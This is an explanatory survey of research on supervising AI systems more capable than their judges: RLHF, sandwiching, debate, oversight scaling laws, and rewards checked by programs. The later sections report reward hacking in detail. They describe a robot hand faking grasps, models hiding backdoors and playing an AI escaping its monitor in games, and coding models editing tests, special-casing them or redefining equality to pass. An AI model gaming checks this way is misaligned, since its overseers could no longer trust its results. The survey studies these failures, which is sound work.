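# Progress since 2023 in supervising, generalizing and validating AI systems more capable than their overseers

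## The three jobs and how success at them is measured

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Most of its practical methods rely on supervision, in which someone judges a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that get good judgments. This works well as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. Since 2023, much of the field has worked on what to do when the judge no longer can.

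In this research, the policy is the model being trained. The judge is the human or model whose verdict on an answer serves as a grade or as the reward. Ground truth is the set of correct answers, which experimenters know and withhold from the supervisor.

### Training from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it on Atari games and simulated robots to train behaviour that a person can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks, and the policy learned to maximize the predicted reward. The person gave feedback on less than 1% of what the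 policy did, and training a new behaviour took about an hour of human time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
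2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings (about 33,000 prompts).
3. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards higher scores. This step used no human labels.

The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. If a contractor preferred response A to response B, the model's predicted probability of that choice is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log of this probability over all the comparisons. Only differences in score affect the prediction, as with chess ratings. The predicted probability that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring response is about 73% for a lead of 1 point and about 95% for a lead of 3 points.

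In the third step, the policy maximizes the score minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy, π₀ is the model from the first step and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from π₀. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a policy optimized too strongly against a reward model ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. The 2026 textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* still teaches the method in this form.

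A reward built this way can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts the human. Developers address this with the penalty and with fresh comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback while the policy was still learning kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The reward can also be wrong because the human is wrong. The method has no remedy for this, because even a reward model that predicted the person perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

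Consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones because the policy can learn them. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. If people can only guess which of two answers is better, the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

The best-known case comes from the same line of work. People watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp objects. OpenAI reported that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to hold it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the single camera angle, from which the fake and real grasps looked alike. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. They could do so because they knew what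 a grasp was and noticed that the hand was not grasping the object.

Judges who usually agree can still make such mistakes. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. That number measures consistency, so it goes up if every contractor overlooks the same flaw, even though the reward gets worse.

The gap widens as the work gets harder. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Jan Leike, a co-author of all three of these OpenAI papers, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2023 that human feedback trains a model to avoid the mistakes humans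 would find, but developers want it to avoid mistakes in general, or at least the ones it knows are mistakes. As long as the judges are good, these two aims lead to nearly the same behavior, so nobody can tell from the grades which one a model has learned.

### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work on this problem, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan, Leike gave the target date as mid-2027.

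The team did not mean to align a superintelligence directly. It wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a very large amount of computing power, and let it work out how to align its more capable successors. That left the team with the job of aligning the first such researcher, and OpenAI split the work up as follows:

- Develop a training method that scales. The training signal would come from AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), together with an understanding of how models extend that supervision to tasks nobody can supervise (generalization).
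- Validate the resulting model, by automating the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic internals.
- Stress-test the whole pipeline, by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods detect them.

Filan objected that a system good enough to do alignment research has to be creative, good at planning and well informed about how misalignment works, which already sounds dangerous. Leike replied that this was an empirical question. He said developers could measure how good a model is at deception or at copying itself out of the company's control, and compare that with how useful it is for research. He also thought the system could do most of the work as small, self-contained tasks, so it would not need long-run goals.

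Burns and colleagues, writing as members of the team, listed further assumptions behind the plan and warned that they might not hold by default. Models that have only learned to predict text must not already be deceiving their developers. Somewhat superhuman models must be good enough to finish the job, and they must exist for long enough before vastly superhuman ones arrive.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share.

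### Where one job ends and the next begins

Oversight, generalization and validation are still good categories for sorting the research, since each job involves answering a different question. To see how they differ, suppose a model writes an 80-page analysis of whether a common blood-pressure drug damages the kidneys. It selects forty trials out of several hundred, writes the code that pools their data, and concludes that the drug is safe. A competent medical statistician has two days to review the analysis.

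Scalable oversight is the job of judging how good a piece of work is. On her own, the statistician reads the summary, checks a handful of trials and finds nothing wrong. She then gets help from a critic, a second model that points out errors. The critic reports that the code drops every patient who left a trial early, and that many of them left because of kidney trouble. She confirms this in ten minutes, though she would probably not have found it herself in two days. She lowers the grade, so the policy receives a lower reward for the flawed work.

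The hope behind this is that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that checking an alleged error is easier still. Filan raised the concern that people might reward critics for criticism that merely sounds right, then use those critics to train more critics like them. Leike called the concern valid and said that researchers would have to measure the problem, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the assisted evaluators flag it.

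Generalization concerns what a model does on tasks nobody can grade. Suppose the developers have graded 500 analyses with the critic's help, and a hospital now asks for one so large that the statistician cannot judge it even with the critic. The model may have learned never to drop inconvenient patients, or it may have learned only not to drop them where a reviewer would notice. Both habits would have earned the same 500 grades, so studying those grades further cannot show which one the model learned. Oversight tries to expand the set of tasks people can grade, and generalization covers whatever tasks remain outside that set. Burns and colleagues describe the two as complementary.

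In validation, auditors who had no part in the grading check whether the model is aligned once training is over. They might set up an analysis in which the model could leave out inconvenient data unnoticed, and see whether it does. They might also look at its internal activations for signs that it represents the exclusion as a problem while it describes the data as complete. The auditors give a verdict on the model but don't change it.

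Leike insisted to Wiblin that this last job be kept separate from the other two, just as machine-learning researchers keep test data out of the training data, because a model trained on a test can pass it easily. If the hospital's developers retrain their model until it no longer falls for the auditors' trap, the trap has become part of the training, and testing the model requires a new one.

The same tool can serve oversight or validation, depending on whether its results feed back into the policy. A critic that helps set rewards is part of oversight, but it can be part of validation if the developers run it once on the finished model. Leike told Filan that training on easy problems and checking on hard ones can similarly serve for training or validation, depending on the set-up.

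### Measuring success

For oversight and generalization, the most useful single number is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues introduced it for experiments in which a small model supervises a larger one, but it fits any case with a lower baseline and an upper limit:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is usually the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on ground truth, which serves as an estimate of what it could do with perfect supervision. In an invented example, the baseline is 60% correct answers, the ceiling is 80% and a new method reaches 75%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, so the method closes three quarters of the gap.

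A PGR of 1 means the imperfect supervision worked as well as ground truth would have. A PGR of 0 means the method did no better than the baseline, and a negative PGR means it did worse. A PGR above 1 is usually a sign that the ceiling was set too low.

PGR doesn't show the size of the gap between baseline and ceiling, and a small gap makes it more sensitive to measurement error. With a baseline of 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a method that reaches 61.5% also has a PGR of 0.75, but an error of up to one point in its measured accuracy could put the PGR anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25. With the 20-point gap, the same error moves it only between 0.70 and 0.80. PGR also depends on the choice of baseline. If a simple existing method already reaches 70% in the 20-point example, the new one closes half of the remaining gap, so a PGR of 0.75 overstates the improvement.

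A bigger limitation is that computing a PGR requires ground truth. Leike told Filan that the tasks he cared about most have none, because alignment researchers disagree about so much that their labels could not settle which research is good. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know and withhold those answers from the supervisor. This makes it tempting to tune a method against the answers it is supposed to do without. Burns and colleagues acknowledged checking against ground truth many times while refining their methods, and they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks as a safeguard. To get around the lack of ground truth, Leike preferred to insert a subtle flaw into a decent piece of work and count how often assisted reviewers find it, since the experimenters then know of at least one flaw.

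PGR is of little use for validation, which has no performance gap to recover. A validation test is judged by how many bad models it catches and how many sound ones it flags by mistake. Measuring this requires models that researchers know to be bad, so the 2023 plan included training some on purpose.

OpenAI set itself a stricter standard than any score. It would not consider the problem solved until its team had also convinced other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and argument, that the solution works. How much a result can help convince them depends heavily on the setting it comes from. Small experiments, typically on benchmark questions with known answers, provide the weakest evidence. Realistic training provides better evidence, because it involves a capable model, open-ended tasks and enough reinforcement learning for the policy to find any flaws in the reward.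 The strongest evidence comes from training and releasing a leading model, where a developer has relied on the method for something people then use.

Training from human feedback has been through all of these. It began in 2017 with games and simulated robots, and by 2022 it was working on GPT-3 with prompts from OpenAI's customers. A year later, Burns and colleagues described it as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Their own study belongs at the bottom of the scale, since they called their methods proofs of concept that they would not recommend deploying. They trained reward models under weak supervision but did not optimize a policy against them, so they had yet to test whether such a reward model would hold up under reinforcement learning.

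## Choosing a stand-in for a supervisor weaker than the model

Researchers have had no generally superhuman system to experiment on, so as a stand-in they pair a supervisor with a model that is better at something and see how well the supervisor does. A poor stand-in can make a method look good for reasons that would not apply to a superhuman system, for example because the supervisor already knew most of the answers.

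### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested placing a model between a group of laypeople and a group of experts. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, whose training text contained a great deal of both accurate and false medical information. Laypeople try to get reliable advice from the model without doctors' help, and doctors then judge the result. If the advice is as good as it would have been had doctors done the training, the laypeople's method of oversight has worked. Cotra wanted tasks like this one, where no program can compute the score, whereas researchers would learn little from Go because its rules already determine who won.

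Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the other from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

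On MMLU, participants working alone got 57% right, the model with its best prompting got 66%, and participants using the model got 75%. The estimate for experts was 90%. On QuALITY, these figures were 49%, 67%, 77% and 94%. With unaided participants as the baseline and experts as the ceiling, the PGR is 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. With the model's best score as the baseline, which a developer could get without any participants, the PGR is only about 0.4 on both.

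Sandwiching requires a model that knows more than its users, so Bowman and colleagues dropped the strongest participant from each group of five. These two people had outscored the model unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), but dropping them also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, while people overseeing a superhuman model would have to judge for themselves when their method had become reliable. That could be hard, since the MMLU group's combined vote was right only 81% of the time when it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

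One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the problem has a good solution, since businesses have faced it for centuries. The commenter expected an owner with legal training to end up with a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though the owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law. This is only an expectation, but it suggests that the remaining gap to the experts may be hard to close.

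Sandwiching stops working once a model outperforms every available expert, because nobody is left to judge the result. It also doesn't cover models that behave well in training only because they recognize that they are being trained. Cotra conceded this and hoped that milder cases would appear early enough to study. Researchers now study that problem separately by training models to have hidden objectives and asking auditors to find them.

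### Hiding information from the judge

In many experiments on debate, a protocol in which two models argue against each other before a judge, the debaters have read a text that the judge cannot see. This gives them an advantage over any judge, however capable, but the advantage is in information, so a single well-chosen quotation can remove it.

But the judge may then benefit from being given evidence without ever having to check a difficult argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage in earlier studies weakened when the judge could read the passage. Notes from Bowman and colleagues' participants fit this explanation. On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer. MMLU had no text to search, so participants cross-examined the assistant,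 for instance by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between. They restarted it twice per question on average, compared with 0.1 times on QuALITY.

The statistician reviewing the drug analysis had all the trials and the code but did not know where to look. An experiment that hides a text from the supervisor reproduces only part of that difficulty. It more closely resembles overseeing an AI agent whose records are too long for anyone to read. To find out whether a method makes up for missing information or helps supervisors use what they already have, experimenters can repeat the test with the text visible and see how much of the gain remains.

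### A smaller model as judge

A small model is cheap enough to use as a judge of a larger one in long training runs, and it can have access to the whole problem. The setup also resembles how developers might use one generation of models to supervise the next. The main difficulty is making the capability gap between the two models large enough to matter.

Elasky and colleagues reported how often each model in their five pairs solved the test problems alone. The problems came from competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that test abstract reasoning.

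| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solve rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 31.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 50.0 |

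The gaps on code are small. In each of those pairs the judge could solve more than half of the problems itself, so it was in a far better position than a person reviewing a million lines of unfamiliar code. The gaps on ARC-AGI-2 are much wider, but they concern one kind of puzzle, and a judge that cannot solve a puzzle may still be able to check a proposed solution.

Solve rates can also mislead because the judge has to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than solve the problems. In the pair of Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, the stronger model's solve rate was 13 points higher, but it was not measurably better than the judge at classifying answers. The stronger model in the gpt-oss pair was not measurably better at this either. Debate did not help in these two pairs, but that may be due more to the lack of a measurable gap in classification than to debate itself.

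In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a policy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge during training, peaking at 74.7% when trained with debate and 77.3% when trained on ground truth, so its lead never exceeded about 11 points. The experiment is useful for studying the moment when a model passes its supervisor, but it doesn't show what happens long afterwards.

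In all of these pairs, the judge and the stronger model came from the same developer. Models with similar training may share mistakes, so the judge may approve an error because it would have made the same one. Similar training could also make the judge unusually good at following the stronger model's sound arguments. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so the sensible check is to repeat the experiment with a judge from another model family.

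A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a flawed proof because of a step that is in fact correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces five datasets to catch this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. They test whether a model recognizes a flawed solution and, for most of the material, whether it finds the error an expert marked. In one part, every argument correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but misidentifies what is wrong with the reasoning or code. *FindTheFlaws* also suggests choosing judges by their scores on such tests, so that the judge is known to be worse at finding errors than the model it oversees.

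### Saturated tests and deliberate handicaps

A dataset is saturated when models get nearly everything on it right. A supervision method can then appear to work just because the policy makes so few mistakes for the supervisor to catch. When Elasky and colleagues looked for test material, they found most benchmarks were either saturated or had unreliable labels.

One way around this is to handicap the policy. Kenton and colleagues say that a similar 2026 study by Wells and others used mathematics problems its policy had already largely mastered, and they think this is why the study limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The limit does produce mistakes, but they may be those of a capable model without enough room to reason, which could be easier to spot than mistakes at the edge of its ability. Part of any improvement may also come from the policy learning to reason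 within the limit.

Experimenters can handicap the judge instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges from several model families, but the commercial ones answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before hearing any debate. So in other runs they instructed judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 91% of the questions correctly with the true belief and 13% with the false one.

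Instructing a judge model to hold a false belief doesn't remove what it knows. After the debates, these judges did even worse, at 8%. The debates may have misled them, or they may have been following their instructions, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers learn more by varying a handicap than by fixing it at one level. If a method stops helping as soon as the handicap is relaxed, the experiment was probably measuring the effect of the handicap.

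### Human judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues also recruited 507 people across five experiments. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the judges in each experiment to start with a false general belief. For instance, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would tend to pick the wrong answer to a narrower question about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s.

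With this approach, the human judges have real misconceptions, which a prompted model only imitates. Balancing true and false beliefs among the judges also makes the results easier to interpret. If most judges started out right, a high score after the debate could reflect what they already knew. With both groups, experimenters can count how many judges switch to the correct answer after a debate and how many abandon it.

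The questions are still much easier to settle than most superhuman work would be. Each offered two claims, one of them true, and a judge with a good reference book could often have looked up the answer. The debaters were prompted models that had not been trained to exploit the judges. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but judges left confused and guessing would have reached 50%, so accuracy after a debate needs comparing with chance as well as with the judges' starting accuracy.

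### Human errors and human answers

Experiments still differ from the real problem, however well experimenters choose the gap between supervisor and model. Burns and colleagues, who trained large models on labels from small ones, named two differences that could make results look too good.

Language models may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because people wrote most of their training text and they get far less practice at predicting small models. Burns and colleagues found signs that larger models have more difficulty copying a small model's errors. A large model may therefore avoid its supervisor's mistakes in an experiment where a small model stands in for the human, but still copy a human's mistakes later. As a check, Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models.

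The other difference is that today's models were trained on human answers to the test tasks, or to very similar ones. Simple science questions, for example, almost certainly appeared in some form in the training text of the GPT-4 models that Burns and colleagues used. A weak supervisor then only has to draw out something people have written, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. Bowman and colleagues had the same worry about their multiple-choice questions, a format that is common on the web.

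In one small experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a stronger model that had learned from images without labels. The stronger model did significantly better than AlexNet, which shows that a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers before. However, the experiment was only a proof of concept, and it used pictures that people can easily label themselves.

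### Extrapolating to wider gaps

If the gaps in today's experiments are narrow, it would help to know how quickly oversight gets worse as they widen. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer with rating E_o and an opponent with rating E_m that tries to get past it. The overseer wins with probability

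p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_m − E_o) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Engels and colleagues used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another decides whether the program contains one. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. For each game, they rated every model separately as overseer and as opponent. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

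The lines differed a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster because stronger models more often produced backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect, so the line mostly reflects programming skill rather than skill at concealment.

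Engels and colleagues then used the lines to predict the success of a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose each point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, crossing a 400-point gap in one step succeeds about 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or about 58% together.

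With the best number of steps for each game, the predicted success rates at a general gap of 400 points were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall for stronger opponents. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These predictions are extrapolations, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1103 to 1377) and no pair was 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without levelling off, and that success at one step doesn't depend on earlier steps. A model that evaded its overseer and then sabotaged the next check would violate the second assumption. The opponents also tried to deceive only because they were prompted to. The numbers are too uncertain to plan around, but the method would be more useful with realistic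 training tasks instead of games.

For a study that has to pick one of these arrangements today, the choice depends mainly on which weakness of the supervisor is under study:

| Stand-in | Suitable for studying | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Whether people can get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do | Compare with the model's best score alone; withhold the answers until the end |
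| Hidden text | Oversight of material too long to read | Show the judge the text and repeat |
| Smaller model as judge | Long training runs | Measure the gap in judging as well as solving; repeat with a judge from another family |
| Handicapped judge or policy | How results change as the gap widens | Try several levels, including no handicap |
| People with false beliefs | Whether arguments correct mistaken judges | Compare with chance; count correct judges who change their minds |

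## Rewarding answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a judge. If a mathematics problem has the answer 204, a short program can compare a model's final answer with 204, and the comparison is equally reliable however capable the model is. A program can also run code against unit tests, which check that the code returns the expected output for a given input. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks as the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games as other applications.

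### One update, step by step

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual algorithm before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network by comparing several answers to the same question. One update works as follows:

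1. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Larger advantages have larger effects.

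Suppose 3 of the 8 answers pass. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.48. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing answer about −0.77. If only one answer had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

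The algorithm limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from an earlier version of itself, as training from human feedback does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often generate far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

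### From Tulu 3 to standard practice

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, gave RLVR its name. It kept the objective used in training from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It used PPO and about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on grade-school mathematics, where it had little room to improve.

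*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that the method could do much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer and a simple output format, not on the content of the reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor, when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts.

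Human graders could not have kept up with the training run, which had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, grading them would take one person more than 40 working years. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training.

It is less clear how much the training adds to what a model can already do. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes it as promoting a correct answer that was already among the base model's 15 most probable guesses. This fits how the update is calculated, since the model learns nothing from a problem on which every answer fails. But a model that has improved on easier problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally, so the range of problems it can learn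 from can grow during a long run.

The method spread quickly. One researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), much of the focus of development has moved from pre-training to later stages such as RLVR. Developers have also extended the method to tasks with less clear-cut answers. *UI-Mate* (2026) automatically generates tasks for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, each with a program that inspects the state of the computer afterwards.

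This made scalable oversight less urgent in mathematics and code. The 2023 plan assumed that models would soon produce work their supervisors could not grade, but a program can grade work even if nobody understands it. Developers could therefore keep improving models at mathematics and programming without better human judges. People still had to decide what the program should check, and any gap they left affected the grading of millions of answers.

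### What a checker leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the key advantage of RLVR is that it has no reward-model error. It says the method can fail only if a model finds answers that pass the check without being correct, but this is a broad exception.

When training rewards only the final answer, every token of a passing response gets the same advantage. If two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right, training reinforces both. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding individual steps, but this again required a learned model to score them. Formal proof checkers such as Lean do better because they check every step, although someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

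Unit tests only cover behaviour that someone thought to test. Code can pass them and still be insecure, hard to maintain or wrong on other inputs. The reward is also the same whether or not the model describes its work honestly. In the blood-pressure example, a program could confirm that the model's code runs and reproduces the reported average, but it would not catch the code dropping patients who left a trial early unless someone had written a test for that.

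Checkers can also train models to guess instead of admitting that they don't know. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists less frequent abstention, poorly calibrated confidence and weaker adherence to instructions among the side effects of RLVR. The paper still describes RLVR as effective in checkable domains, but recommends treating the reported gains in reasoning as provisional until studies control for these side effects.

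Some of these gaps can be fixed. *UI-Mate* requires each checker to return 0 on the computer's starting state and 1 on a finished reference state. A checker for "save the report as a PDF" could meet both conditions by looking only for a file with the right name, but it would also accept an empty file. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that stress-tests and repairs the checkers.

### Errors in the tests themselves

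Two audits by OpenAI illustrate how hard it is to write good tests. Both cover benchmarks made from real changes to software projects, in which a model has to modify the code and is graded with tests.

The first, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, even though experts had screened the whole benchmark in 2024. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the problem description. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for whole features that were missing from the description.

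OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, which helps models pass tests that demand details the problem doesn't state.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

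For training, tests that check too little are probably worse than tests that are too strict, because they reward incomplete answers rather than fail to reward good ones. Engineers in the second audit named insufficient coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's AI-assisted review. Training sets may have different error rates from evaluation sets like this one, but they need many more tasks, so developers probably couldn't give each task this much expert attention.

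### How often models exploit tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit tests by giving them coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. They changed the tests to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 3 where the description implies 2. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test, so any model that passed had cheated.

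GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which researchers had changed a single expected value, but on 2.9% of similar tasks based on shorter, self-contained programming problems. Some models edited the tests against instructions. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected value, counted how often the test called a function, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

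The rates depended heavily on the set-up. In all the cases below, the tests contradicted each other directly.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

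The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, partly because a model can't tailor its code to a wrong value it can't see, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Other models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

Zhong and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare them before and after RLVR, so their results don't show that RLVR taught the cheating. The rates also apply only when honest success is impossible, which is unusual in everyday programming but much more common in training, where some problems are beyond the policy's ability. If one answer in a group of eight passes by exploiting the test and the honest ones all fail, the exploit gets the full +2.65.

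By June 2026, cheating had made a leading model's abilities difficult to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

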